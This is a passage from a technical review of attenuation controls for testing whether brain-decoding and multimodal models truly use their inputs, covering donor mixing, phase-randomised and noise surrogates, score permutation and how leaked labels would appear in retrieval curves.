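In *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) scaled the action input to world models, which predict how a system will respond to actions. They multiplied this input by a fixed factor in trained models of six simulated control tasks, and measured how well each model's predictions distinguished the action actually taken from randomly drawn alternatives. The results are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information, summed over the six tasks.

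| Scaling factor | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence (nats per tested step) | 15.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 0 |

With the action scaled to a tenth of its size, 47% of the evidence remained. The evidence must fall to zero when the factor is 0, because a model that receives no action has to score all actions alike. A yes/no test for whether the action mattered barely detected the scaling, coming out positive in 184 to 189 of 192 cases at every factor above zero. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the evidence rose from 0.016 to 0.072 nats as the input shrank.

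Scaling the action reduced the evidence partly because these models also receive the state of the system, so scaling changes the action's size relative to the state. Scaling a whole MEG window has no such effect. Xu and colleagues also refitted the scoring step at each scaling factor, which a control on a frozen system would not do. They also tried deleting a random subset of the action's coordinates, which, unlike scaling, removes information. The evidence was then 13.9 nats with three quarters of the coordinates left, 8.5 with half and 5.7 with a quarter.

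### Choosing the donors

For each query, Zhang and colleagues draw a donor from the same evaluation set. They look first for a window from the same person but a different sentence. If repeated attempts find none, they accept a window from anyone, as long as the sentence differs.

The donor recording comes from the same person because the encoder has a separate layer for each listener. A donor from someone else would pass through the wrong layer, which alone might lower accuracy. Recordings from one person are also more likely to have similar strength, which the mixing formula assumes.

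The donor has to come from a different sentence. GCB pools evidence by sentence, so a window from the same sentence would still support the right group of candidates, and GCB's gain could survive even at α = 0. Repeated hearings of the same sentence must share a label. The Gwilliams test has 49 recordings of each audio window from only 27 people, so some people heard the same audio more than once. If each hearing had its own label, a second recording of the target window could be chosen as the donor.

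The researchers draw all donors once, with a fixed random seed, so each query keeps its donor as α changes. Differences between settings therefore come from the mixing proportions, not a new draw. However, a single draw can't show how much the results depend on which donors were chosen. Repeating the whole curve with a few other seeds would show this with little extra work.

They also draw with replacement, so one window can be the donor for several queries. If all windows are equally likely, about 37% are never used. Shuffling the windows among the queries would use each exactly once. At α = 0 the model would then receive the same set of recordings as in the ordinary test, but paired with the wrong targets, which makes the comparison a little cleaner. A tester who shuffles must still check that no window is assigned to a query from its own sentence.

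Mixing takes place after preprocessing and before the encoder. If it came earlier, preprocessing would act on the mixture, and steps such as the limit on extreme values would treat it differently from its two parts. As a small side effect of mixing later, the mixed values can exceed that limit, by up to 41% at α = 0.5, but only where the query and donor are both extreme at the same sensor and moment.

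### Results on the Gwilliams data

Zhang and colleagues ran the control on all 71,736 queries with one trained encoder. Chance is 0.068%.

| α | Base R@1 | R@1 with GCB | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 44.1% | 52.7% | +8.6 |
| 0.75 | 27.5% | 34.2% | +6.6 |
| 0.50 | 12.4% | 15.1% | +2.7 |
| 0.25 | 3.0% | 3.3% | +0.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 0.00 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 |

The gains come from unrounded figures, so one of them differs by 0.1 from the difference between the columns.

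Both the base accuracy and the gain disappear as the original recording is removed. Accuracy falls much faster than α. The base model keeps 62% of its original R@1 with three quarters of the power retained, 28% with half, and 7% with a quarter. The largest single drop, 16.6 points, is between the intact recordings and the first mixture, and the researchers tested no settings in between. Anyone repeating the control on a similar model would benefit from adding one or two settings there, such as α = 0.90, since settings below 0.25 leave little to measure.

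### The donor's own target

Because the donors come from the evaluation set, each donor's own correct answer is in the candidate pool. Mixing therefore dilutes the evidence for the query's target and adds evidence for a competing candidate.

At α = 0 the model still has evidence to use, because it receives an intact recording of someone listening to a different passage. It should rank that passage first about 44% of the time, as it does in the ordinary test, and the control counts each of these as an error. The donor's sentence can never contain the query's target, and the model should choose a candidate from that sentence for a little under half of the queries, so the expected R@1 falls to about 0.04%, which is below chance. The reported figure, 0.1% after rounding, corresponds to at least 36 correct queries, compared with about 26 expected. That excess is too small to interpret without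 the exact count.

We can use the symmetry of the mixing formula to estimate how often the donor's target ranks first at other values of α. Swapping the query and the donor turns a mixture at α into one at 1 − α. If the two are about equally likely to be drawn in either role, the donor's target should rank first at α as often as the query's target does at 1 − α. The middle column below is measured, and the last column is predicted from this symmetry.

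| α | Query's target first (measured) | Donor's target first (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 27.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.50 | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| 0.25 | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| 0.00 | 0.1% | 44.1% |

The prediction suggests that competition matters little under mild attenuation. At α = 0.75, removing the donor's target from the pool could restore at most the 3.0% of queries that it wins, out of 16.6 points lost. At α = 0.25 it could restore up to 27.5 of the 41.1 points lost, so an R@1 of 3.0% there may say more about the rival than about how little of the original evidence the model can still use. (Other windows from the donor's sentence overlap with the donor's target and may also win some queries, which these limits leave out.)

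It would also be useful to count how often the donor's target ranks first at each setting, which needs no new encoder runs because the scores already exist. Counts close to the prediction would show that the encoder still works normally on mixtures and is finding whichever recording dominates. If both targets rarely ranked first, something about the mixtures themselves would be disrupting the encoder. A tester could also draw donors from the validation set, whose audio isn't in the test pool, and compare the two curves. Artificial signals avoid introducing a competing target because they have no correct answer.

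The rival also affects the test of GCB. Zhang and colleagues draw a donor for each window separately, so across the dozen or so windows of a sentence, the donors' support is spread over many sentences. The original parts of the mixtures all support the correct sentence, which gives it an advantage when GCB pools the evidence. A harder version, also a suggestion, would take all the donors for a group from one other sentence, in their original order. At α = 0.5, the two sentences would then have equal support. At α = 0, the input would be an intact recording of the donor sentence, and GCB should produce its usual gain if the tester scores the donors' targets instead of the queries'.

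### A donor without a rival pattern

In some fields the tester can create a donor that matches the query in everything except the evidence. In *Seeing Is Not Addressing*, Jeon, Yang and colleagues (2026) study models that find images from a text description. They rendered objects with ten surface patterns, such as striped or dotted, and blended each image with a plain version of the same object in the same position and lighting. "Plain" is one of the ten answers, so the donor isn't fully neutral. They blended only the images being searched and left the text query unchanged.

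The component under test uses example images to compute a direction that separates one pattern from the others, then shifts the text query along that direction. The measure is mean average precision, which is 1 if all the right images rank first and 0.1 by chance in this setup.

| Strength of pattern | Without component | With component | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.635 | 0.878 | 0.243 |
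| 0.50 | 0.590 | 0.845 | 0.255 |
| 0.20 | 0.519 | 0.774 | 0.255 |
| 0.10 | 0.416 | 0.659 | 0.243 |
| 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

As the pattern fades, overall precision falls, but the component's improvement stays at about 0.25 until the pattern is gone completely. The paper instead describes this benefit as weakening with the pattern. The improvement probably holds for two reasons. First, Jeon and colleagues recompute the direction and reselect its strength at every level, so the component adapts to the fainter pattern. Second, blending with a plain image mostly makes the pattern fainter without covering it, which is close to shrinking the input. With the pattern at a tenth of its strength, the recomputed direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.825 to the original, where 1 would mean no change.

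So a plain donor removes most of the competition but may also remove most of the dilution. For MEG, the nearest equivalent might be a recording of the same person in silence, which contains ordinary background activity but no response to any candidate.

### Whole-input swaps in machine translation

Researchers were replacing real inputs with mismatched ones well before this, usually all at once. The practice is well documented in multimodal translation, where a system translates a caption with the help of the image it describes. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, Elliott (2018) shuffled the images among 1,014 captions five times and compared translation quality with the right and the wrong image. On Meteor, which scores similarity to a human translation, one system dropped from 55.0 to 53.3 with the wrong image, another dropped from 57.0 to 56.8, and the third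 stayed at 57.3. The result also depended on the measure. Judged by the probability each system gave to the human translation, the system that had stayed at 57.3 was sensitive to the image, and the one that had lost 0.2 points was not.

In *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) suspected that the captions already contained everything needed for translation. They hid all but the first few words of each caption, trained new models on the shortened text, and then gave those models the wrong images.

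| Words visible | Meteor with right image | Loss with wrong image | Loss for a text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 42.2 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 64.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| All | 70.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The image mattered more when there was less text. A flat result in a swap test can therefore mean that the test items don't require the input, even if the model can use it. In the table, a wrong image is also worse than none. With four words visible, the score drops by 6.4 points with a wrong image, compared with 3.7 for a model that never had images. When Caglayan and colleagues also used wrong images in training, the models learned to ignore the images and performed about as well as the text-only ones.

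Later work also found that a wrong input can do more harm than a missing one. In *Beyond Triplet* (2022), removing the image brought two translation models down to the text-only baseline, while a wrong image pushed one of them below it. *CellChain* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 language models which of two cell lines was more sensitive to a drug, and gave them each line's record with other drugs. Accuracy was 13.0 points higher with the correct records than with the two records exchanged. The advantage over a condition with no records was only 6.2 points (95% interval −0.3 to 12.2), though that comparison isn't exact because the condition also left out the cells' measured responses to the drug. With just two candidates, exchanging the records turns evidence for the right answer into evidence for the wrong one, so the drop after a swap can overstate how much the correct input was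 contributing.

In translation, *Vision Matters When It Should* (2021) then examined whether the standard dataset, whose translators had not seen the images, was teaching models to ignore them. Futeral, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Ambiguity with Images*, released CoMMuTE, a set of ambiguous sentences whose correct translation depends on the image. Mąka, Andruszkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation*, used it to test current models that accept both text and images. One of them, Qwen3-VL 8B, chose the correct German translation from two options 75.3% of the time. Further training on the standard dataset raised its ordinary translation score (BLEU) from 34.8 to 39.0 but lowered its accuracy on the ambiguous sentences to 69.3%. Mąka and colleagues then used wrong images during training to find the words whose probability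 depended on the image and gave those words more weight, which raised accuracy to 77.2%.

On the harder test in *VIDA* (2026), the larger Qwen3.5-27B resolved every marked ambiguity in fewer than half of the cases. In *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to predict from the text alone whether a sentence needs its image. Their dataset has 3,053 sentences, drawn mainly from collections of ambiguous cases, and 1,242 of them needed the image.

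## Diluting the input with surrogate signals

With real donors, a single curve cannot distinguish the loss of evidence from competition by the donor's own target. Other kinds of degradation have different side effects. For example, artificial noise may be unlike anything in the encoder's training data. A result that appears under several kinds of degradation is less likely to be caused by the side effects of one.

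Every degradation also leaves part of the input intact, and any cue in that part keeps its full strength however low α goes. Surrogates make use of this by keeping chosen statistical properties of real inputs in an artificial signal and destroying others. Testing a model on them can show whether the properties they keep are enough to produce correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues tried three variants besides mixing in real MEG. They scrambled the timing within each recording, mixed in noise with realistic relations between sensors, and shuffled the finished scores. They added the scrambled recordings and the noise after preprocessing and before the encoder, using the same square-root formula as for the real donors.

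### Phase randomisation

A Fourier transform rewrites a sensor's trace as a sum of sine waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. For sensor $c$ and frequency $f$, the transform is

$$X_c(f) = A_c(f)\,e^{i\phi_c(f)},$$

with amplitude $A_c(f)$ and phase $\phi_c(f)$. Zhang and colleagues make the surrogate as follows.

1. Transform each sensor's 360 samples, which gives waves from 0 to 60 Hz in steps of a third of a hertz.
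2. Keep all the amplitudes.
3. Replace the phases with random angles, except at 0 and 60 Hz, where a real-valued signal has no free phase.
4. Invert the transform to get a new trace.

The new trace has the same power at every frequency as the old one, and so the same overall strength, but its peaks fall at different times. The retrieval score compares the brain and audio matrices time point by time point, so moving the peaks should remove most of the information that identifies the right audio.

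The surrogate is made from the query itself, so the input still has the query's power spectrum at α = 0. Base R@1 there is 0.1%, which suggests that the frozen encoder can do little with the spectrum alone. Because of rounding, the true value could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, so accuracy could still be about twice the chance level of 0.068%.

The method comes from physics. In *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992) tested whether irregular measurements such as brain waves and sunspot counts contained nonlinear structure or were just random fluctuations with a particular power spectrum. They computed a statistic on the data and on many phase-randomised copies, using an algorithm they credit to Osborne and co-workers and to others who found it independently. If the value for the data lay far outside the range for the copies, the power spectrum could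 not explain it. An attenuation control applies the same reasoning to retrieval accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply on the copies, the model needed more than the power spectrum.

The procedure is known to work poorly when the window's first and last values differ. A Fourier transform treats the window as one cycle of an endlessly repeating signal, so the difference acts as a sudden jump. A jump contains power at all frequencies, and randomising the phases spreads that power over the whole window as a fine ripple. Schreiber and Schmitz (2000), in *Surrogate time series*, measure the mismatch as the squared difference between the two end values divided by the sum of all the values' squared deviations from their mean. In their example, a mismatch of 0.45% was enough to make the surrogate visibly rougher than the original. Trimming the series from 1,500 to 1,350 points, so that the ends matched,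 removed the ripple. A tester with fixed three-second windows can't trim them, but could randomise a longer stretch of recording with matching ends and cut the window out of that. The surrogate would then have the spectrum of the longer stretch, not of the window.

### Relations between sensors

Brain activity reaches many sensors at once, so their traces are related. Two MEG sensors on opposite sides of an active patch of cortex, for example, may record the same wave with opposite signs. Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*, showed how to keep such relations. The linear relation between sensors $j$ and $k$ at a given frequency depends on their phases only through the difference:

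$$X_k\,\overline{X_j} = A_k e^{i\phi_k} \cdot A_j e^{-i\phi_j} = A_k A_j\,e^{i(\phi_k-\phi_j)},$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the phase. Adding the same random angle to both phases leaves the difference unchanged. The method therefore draws one random angle per frequency and adds it to the phase of every sensor.

With a single sensor, adding a random angle and substituting one both give a uniformly random result. The choice matters a great deal when there are several sensors, as an invented example at one frequency shows.

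| Treatment of the phases | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30° | 210° | 180° |
| Add the same random angle (100°) to both | 130° | 310° | 180° |
| Substitute a separate random angle for each | 100° | 145° | 45° |
| Substitute the same random angle (100°) for both | 100° | 100° | 0° |

Zhang and colleagues describe their phases as independent, which suggests that they drew them separately for each sensor. If so, their surrogate destroys the relations between sensors as well as the timing. Schreiber and Schmitz illustrate this loss with a person's breathing and heart rate. They compare surrogates that keep the correlation between the two with surrogates made separately for each.

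*EEG-FM-Audit* (Wang, Yang and Coyle, 2026) replaces every channel's phases with one shared set of angles to test whether EEG models rely on timing. This keeps each channel's power spectrum, as intended, but it also puts all channels exactly in phase at every frequency, so the two sensors with opposite signs would now rise and fall together. Any loss of accuracy could then come from this artificial synchrony as well as from the scrambled timing. Adding the shared angles to the original phases, as Prichard and Theiler do, avoids the problem and is no harder to do.

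### When the evidence is in the amplitudes

Phase randomisation attenuates the evidence only if the evidence is in the phases. In *Visual Semantic Decoding of Electrocorticography from Video Stimuli using End-to-End Deep Learning*, Ho, Villalobos and colleagues (2026) used recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain to decode whether people were watching faces, text or landscapes. Power between 80 and 150 Hz contributed greatly to the decoder's accuracy. A phase surrogate keeps the total power in that band and loses only how the power changes over time, so such a decoder might stay well above chance at α = 0. It would still be using the kind of brain activity it should use, so this result would not reveal a shortcut.

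Some models hardly register phase. Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026), in *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, examined five models that other groups had trained on large collections of unlabelled EEG. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier to distinguish its embeddings of real recordings from those of phase surrogates. The classifier could clearly do this with embeddings from REVE and LaBraM. For BIOT, which receives only the strengths of the frequencies, it did barely better than a classifier that used only the power spectrum, and for CSBrain and CBraMod it did no better. A flat attenuation curve from a model like CSBrain or CBraMod would therefore be little evidence of whether the model uses brain activity.

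Avramidis and colleagues used a refined surrogate that also keeps the distribution of values. Plain phase randomisation pulls this distribution towards a bell curve, so a trace with a few large spikes, as a blink might cause, loses them. The refined method, which Schreiber and Schmitz describe, restores the original amplitude at each frequency, then replaces each value in the surrogate with the value of the same rank in the original. It repeats both steps until nothing changes. The match to the spectrum is only approximate, so Avramidis and colleagues compare their classifiers with one based on the spectrum alone.

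The choice between the plain and refined methods can affect the result. *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026) used both kinds of surrogate, as well as recordings with shuffled blocks of time, to test a model that reconstructs brain signals. Performance dropped substantially in every case, and the average drop was largest for plain phase randomisation. The study retrained the model on each surrogate dataset, so the drops reflect how much a model can learn from such data, not what a frozen model relied on.

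The opposite manipulation keeps the phases and changes the amplitudes. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) either removes the peaks from a recording's spectrum or flattens the broad background beneath them. It also includes a sham condition, which applies the transform and its inverse without changing the spectrum. A sham is worth adding to any Fourier-based control, because if accuracy is lower on the sham than on the untouched input, the processing itself is distorting the signal.

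### Noise with the sensors' covariance

Independent noise at every sensor is easy to generate but unrealistic, because neighbouring MEG sensors pick up much of the same activity. Zhang and colleagues therefore generate noise with the covariance of real recordings, meaning each sensor's variance and how much each pair of sensors varies together. They estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from 2,048 randomly chosen windows, after subtracting each sensor's mean over time. The matrix has 21,736 distinct entries for the 208 sensors, and the windows contain about 737,000 time points.

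To turn independent noise into noise with this covariance, they factorise the matrix as $\Sigma = LL^{\top}$, where $L$ has zeros above its diagonal (a Cholesky factorisation). If $g$ is a list of 208 independent random numbers with variance 1, then $Lg$ has covariance

$$L\,\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]\,L^{\top} = LL^{\top} = \Sigma.$$

Adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ makes the factorisation numerically stable. The researchers then scale the noise to the query's root-mean-square amplitude (the square root of its average squared value) and mix it with the query. α therefore measures retained power more accurately than it does with real donors, whose strength may differ from the query's.

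The noise keeps the query's overall strength and the typical relations between sensors, but destroys the timing and frequency content. It also loses any relations between sensors specific to the query or the listener, because the covariance is an average over many windows. At α = 0, strength is therefore the only property of the individual recording that remains.

### Permuting the scores

The last variant leaves the recording alone and degrades the table of base scores. For each query, Zhang and colleagues make a copy of its row of scores and shuffle the copy, so that every candidate receives the score of a randomly chosen candidate. They standardise both rows by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, mix them with the same square-root weights as before, and then restore the original row's mean and standard deviation. Shuffling changes neither of these, so the procedure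 simply mixes each score's distance from the mean. A candidate with original score $a$ and shuffled score $b$, in a row with mean $m$, ends up with

$$m + \sqrt{\alpha}\,(a - m) + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,(b - m).$$ An invented row of four candidates, with a mean of 5, shows the effect at α = 0.5.

| Candidate | Original score | Shuffled score | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9 | 3 | 6.41 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 7.83 |
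| C | 3 | 5 | 3.59 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2.17 |

The target's mixed score, for example, is 5 + 0.707 × (4 − 2) = 6.41. Candidate B, which received the highest shuffled score by chance, now ranks first.

This variant tests only the added component, here Group Context Bias (GCB). Base R@1 has to fall as α falls, whatever produced the scores. Shuffling the scores would lower R@1 even if the encoder had identified every target from a leaked file number, so the fall in base accuracy cannot show whether the encoder uses the brain signal.

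It is a clean test of GCB, however, because the encoder never receives an unfamiliar input and the sentence grouping is unchanged. At α = 0, each row contains exactly its original scores in a random order, so GCB has the same cut-offs and excesses as in the ordinary test. The gain still disappears, which shows that the grouping does not produce it from just any realistic set of scores.

### Results at equal α and at equal accuracy

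Zhang and colleagues ran all three variants on the Gwilliams queries. With the intact recordings, base R@1 is 44.1% and GCB adds 8.6 percentage points. Each cell below shows base R@1, then the gain from GCB in percentage points.

| α | Covariance-matched noise | Score permutation | Phase randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 30.5%, +6.4 | 26.8%, +7.6 | 15.3%, +3.5 |
| 0.50 | 18.0%, +3.4 | 11.3%, +3.5 | 5.2%, +0.8 |
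| 0.25 | 6.5%, +0.8 | 2.4%, +0.4 | 1.4%, +0.1 |
| 0.10 | 1.6%, 0.0 | 0.6%, 0.0 | 0.4%, 0.0 |
| 0.00 | 0.1%, 0.0 | 0.1%, 0.0 | 0.1%, 0.0 |

The gain disappears with all three surrogates, as it did with real donors. Only real donors add a competing target to the mixture, so competition from such targets cannot be the only reason the gain disappears.

At α = 0.75, the gain under phase randomisation is about half the gain under the other variants. Base R@1 is also about half as high, and GCB has less to amplify when the base scores are worse, so the smaller gain does not by itself show that GCB depends especially on phase. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing variants at the same α, and plot the gain against base R@1 instead.

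The next table makes that comparison at the two accuracy levels that phase randomisation reaches at α = 0.75 and 0.50. The gains for the other variants at those levels are linear interpolations between the measured points.

| Variant | Gain at α = 0.75 | Gain at base R@1 of 15.3% | Gain at base R@1 of 5.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase randomisation | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Real MEG donors | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
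| Covariance-matched noise | 6.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Score permutation | 7.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

At equal accuracy, phase randomisation is no longer unusual, and its gains are nearly the same as those for real donors. GCB seems to depend on the quality of the base scores, and not especially on phase.

α is a poor common scale because it sets the share of power, not the share of usable evidence. Suppose the encoder relies on activity below 10 Hz. Noise that is independent from one time point to the next spreads its power evenly from 0 to 60 Hz, so only a sixth of it falls below 10 Hz. A phase surrogate has the same spectrum as the query, and brain recordings have most of their power at low frequencies, so a much larger share of its power falls in that range. This may be why covariance-matched noise reduces base R@1 the least at every setting above zero.

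It doesn't explain why phase surrogates lower R@1 more than real donors, which have similar spectra. The encoder may have learned to cancel ordinary background activity by combining sensors, and separate random phases break the relations between sensors that this depends on. Repeating the test with Prichard and Theiler's shared angles would check this. If the explanation is right, base R@1 at α = 0.75 should rise from 15.3% towards the 27.5% reached with real donors.

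At equal accuracy, score permutation still leaves GCB with the largest gains. This doesn't depend on the interpolation, because at α = 0.75 score permutation has a slightly lower base R@1 than real donors (26.8% against 27.5%), yet GCB's gain is a full point higher. Shuffling scatters false high scores over unrelated sentences, where they rarely reinforce each other. When an encoder makes an error on a degraded recording, it is more likely to give high scores to several overlapping windows of the same wrong sentence, which GCB would then count as consistent support. Score permutation may therefore overstate how well a pooling component handles weak evidence.

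### Shuffling and shifting in time

Shuffling the time points of a recording is older and simpler than phase randomisation. Theiler and colleagues mention its use in testing whether the order of stock-market returns mattered. Shuffling keeps every value, and hence the mean and variance, but destroys the order and flattens the power spectrum. If all sensors share one permutation, it also keeps the pattern across sensors at each time point.

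*NeuroMotion* (2026), which decodes movement from EEG, applies such a shared permutation to two-second windows and keeps each window paired with its own movement. The results on two datasets indicate that temporal order contributes substantially to decoding. On a third, accuracy also drops markedly, but the patterns across sensors at each moment still carry some information.

Collautti, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs*, use shuffling differently. Their system takes EEG from a person silently reading a sentence, retrieves the three closest sentences from the training data, and has a language model merge them into one. The score is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the output and the true sentence. For the baseline, the researchers shuffle each recording in time, then assign the shuffled recordings to the test sentences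 at random. Averaged over nine readers, real EEG scores 0.181 and the baseline 0.139. The difference is statistically significant for four of the nine readers.

Randomly assigning recordings to sentences breaks every link between them, including duration, so even unshuffled EEG would give the system no information about its new sentence. Longer sentences generally take longer to read, and the researchers pad all of a reader's recordings with zeros to the same length, so the amount of padding could reveal roughly how long the sentence was. Only the real EEG keeps this cue, so the difference of 0.042 between it and the baseline could come partly from reading time. Shuffling only the recorded part, and leaving each recording with its own sentence and padding, would test for this.

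Shifting keeps far more of the signal than shuffling. In the 2015 *Brain-to-text* study, the half-length shift displaced the training recordings by roughly two to five minutes against the speech labels, with a different shift point for each test phrase. This removes only the match between signal and label, and preserves the signal's frequency content, the relations between electrodes, and how often the labels occur.

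The same treatment can be applied to a frozen model at test time, with the shifted recording as the donor in the mixing formula. Consecutive queries then get consecutive donor windows, which often produces the harder test for GCB, where all the donors come from one other sentence. The shift must be long enough that the donor doesn't overlap the query's own sentence or a repetition of it.

### Choosing a surrogate for a suspected cue

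To test whether a model can exploit a particular cue, the tester needs a surrogate that preserves the cue and destroys as much else as possible. If accuracy at α = 0 stays above the input-blind baseline, the preserved properties are enough for some correct answers. If accuracy falls to the baseline, the frozen model cannot use those properties alone, though they might still help when combined with other evidence. If a surrogate preserves several properties, a second one that preserves fewer can narrow down which is responsible.

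| Suspected cue | Surrogate that preserves it | What the surrogate destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strength of the recording | Covariance-matched noise, scaled to the query | Timing and frequency content |
| Power at each frequency | Phase randomisation with separate angles for each sensor | Timing and relations between sensors |
| Relations between sensors at each frequency | Phase randomisation with the same angles added to all sensors | Timing relative to the sound |
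| Extreme values, such as those from blinks | Phase randomisation that restores the distribution of values | Timing of the extremes |
| Momentary patterns across sensors | Time shuffling with one permutation for all sensors | Order and frequency content |
| Length of the recording | Time shuffling or noise of the same length, with the original pairing | Order of the signal |
| Timing of words | Noise cut into the original word windows | All brain activity |
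| How often each label occurs | Recordings shifted against their labels | Match between recording and label |
| Grouping of windows into sentences | Score permutation | Link between scores and candidates |

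## Reading the curve: expected shapes, worked numbers and statistics

On the Gwilliams data, diluting the recordings reduces base R@1 to chance and the gain from Group Context Bias (GCB) to zero. To interpret this, the tester needs to know how fast each should fall if the claim is true, and what the curve would look like if a shortcut were responsible. A simple model of the scores gives approximate answers to both.

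### What dilution alone predicts

Suppose that each candidate's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1. The 1,463 wrong candidates have mean 0, and the target has mean $d$, which represents the strength of the evidence. The target ranks first if it beats the best of the others, so with $N$ candidates

$$\text{R@1} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx.$$

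Here $\phi(x-d)$ is the probability density of the target scoring $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the probability that all the other candidates score less than $x$. *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?* uses the same formula for people who must pick out a signal from several alternatives. *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* (Zheng and Benjamini, 2016) shows that it also approximates the accuracy of an ideal classifier in many problems with high-dimensional data.

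The best of 1,463 such draws averages about 3.35. $d$ has to be about 3.2 for the target to come first 44.1% of the time, as in the running example.

Mixing multiplies the query by $\sqrt{\alpha}$. If the scores change in proportion, the target's mean score drops to $\sqrt{\alpha}\,d$, while the donor's contribution keeps the variance at 1. The table compares the resulting predictions, which Zhang and colleagues did not make, with two of their measured curves.

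| α | Target's mean score | Predicted R@1 | Measured, real donors | Measured, score permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.76 | 29% | 27.5% | 26.8% |
| 0.50 | 2.26 | 15% | 12.4% | 11.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 5% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.10 | 1.01 | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

So the steep early fall in accuracy is roughly what dilution should produce, and doesn't suggest that the encoder is fragile. Zheng and Benjamini's method for converting accuracy into information makes the reason clearer. They estimate the information as $d^2/2$ nats, which comes to 5.1 nats for the intact recordings. Replacing $d$ with $\sqrt{\alpha}\,d$ multiplies this by α, so a quarter of the power carries a quarter of the information, or 1.3 nats. Singling out one of 1,464 equally likely candidates takes 7.3 nats. R@1 falls much faster than the information because the target has to beat the best of 1,463 others. (The estimate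 assumes an ideal classifier, so for a real encoder it is only a rough guide to the information in the scores.)

The measured values are a little lower than predicted. With real donors, part of the difference could come from the donor's own target, which competes with the query's. Giving that candidate a mean of $\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,d$ in the model lowers the predictions by at most about one percentage point, to 28.5%, 13.7%, 3.7% and 0.9%. The effect is small because, although the donor's target should score highest for many queries at low α, the query's own target would have been outscored by another candidate in nearly all of those cases anyway.

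Score permutation has no competing target, yet its accuracy is lower still. It also applies the model's dilution exactly, without using the encoder, so the discrepancy must come from the assumptions about the scores. Independence is doubtful because the audio windows overlap and neighbouring candidates are likely to have similar scores. The assumption of equal variance also affects the predictions. Zheng and Benjamini give a version of the formula without it, and if the target's scores had twice the standard deviation of the others', the predictions would be about 35%, 23%, 9% and 2%.

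The model is therefore useful for judging a curve's general steepness but not differences of a few points. The score-permutation curve from the same run is a better reference for those, because it uses the real scores and doesn't assume bell curves. The real-donor curve stays within about one point of it at every setting, which suggests that the encoder handles the mixtures much as simple dilution would. The phase-randomisation curve falls far below it, which dilution alone can't explain.

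### How a leaked label would show up

Suppose GCB had a leaked label for the correct sentence and always moved that sentence's candidates to the top. With no evidence in the recordings, the system would be guessing among those candidates. It would reach the 8.4% (123/1,464) that a cue to the sentence alone allows, or about 6,000 correct queries. The measured R@1 with GCB at α = 0 is 0.1%, or at most 108 correct queries, which rules out this kind of leak.

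A leak would be even easier to detect when some evidence remains. Knowing the sentence reduces the target's competitors from 1,463 to about 11, and weak evidence is often enough to rank the target above those 11. For a sentence of 12 candidates, the formula gives an R@1 of 92% on intact recordings. This is a slight overestimate, since the measured R@1 is 87.9% when only candidates from the correct sentence are ranked. At α = 0.25, the formula gives an R@1 of 51% with the sentence label and 5% without it, a gain of 46 points.

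A leak could also be much subtler. Suppose the label is always right, but the component gives the correct sentence a fixed bonus just large enough to produce the 8.6-point gain seen on intact recordings. In the model, that bonus is 0.23 standard deviations. At α = 0 it would raise R@1 from 0.07% to 0.14%, which is easy to miss in results rounded to a tenth of a point.

For comparison, the tester also needs the expected gain of a component that really does depend on the evidence. Research on human hearing offers a formula. Boothroyd and Nittrouer (1988), in *Mathematical treatment of context effects in phoneme and word recognition*, played real words and nonsense syllables to 32 listeners at four levels of background noise. In the loudest noise, listeners recognised 43.7% of the individual speech sounds in nonsense syllables and 53.1% in real words. In the quietest, they recognised 85.1% and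 91.8%. The researchers warn against measuring the benefit of context in percentage points, because there is little room for a difference when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. They relate accuracy with context, $p_c$, to accuracy without it, $p_i$, by

$$p_c = 1-(1-p_i)^k,$$

where $k = 1$ means that context doesn't help. The formula treats context as extra, independent information about the sound, and assumes that noise degrades this information along with the sound itself. For speech sounds in words, $k$ averaged 1.32 and had no significant correlation with accuracy in nonsense syllables.

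GCB's gain on intact recordings corresponds to $k = 1.29$. Keeping $k$ at that value gives the expected gain of a component whose help weakens in step with the base model's evidence. The table compares this expected gain with the gains for the two leaks, all in percentage points.

| α | Leaked label, sentence always on top | Leaked label, small bonus | Constant $k$ | Measured gain, real donors |
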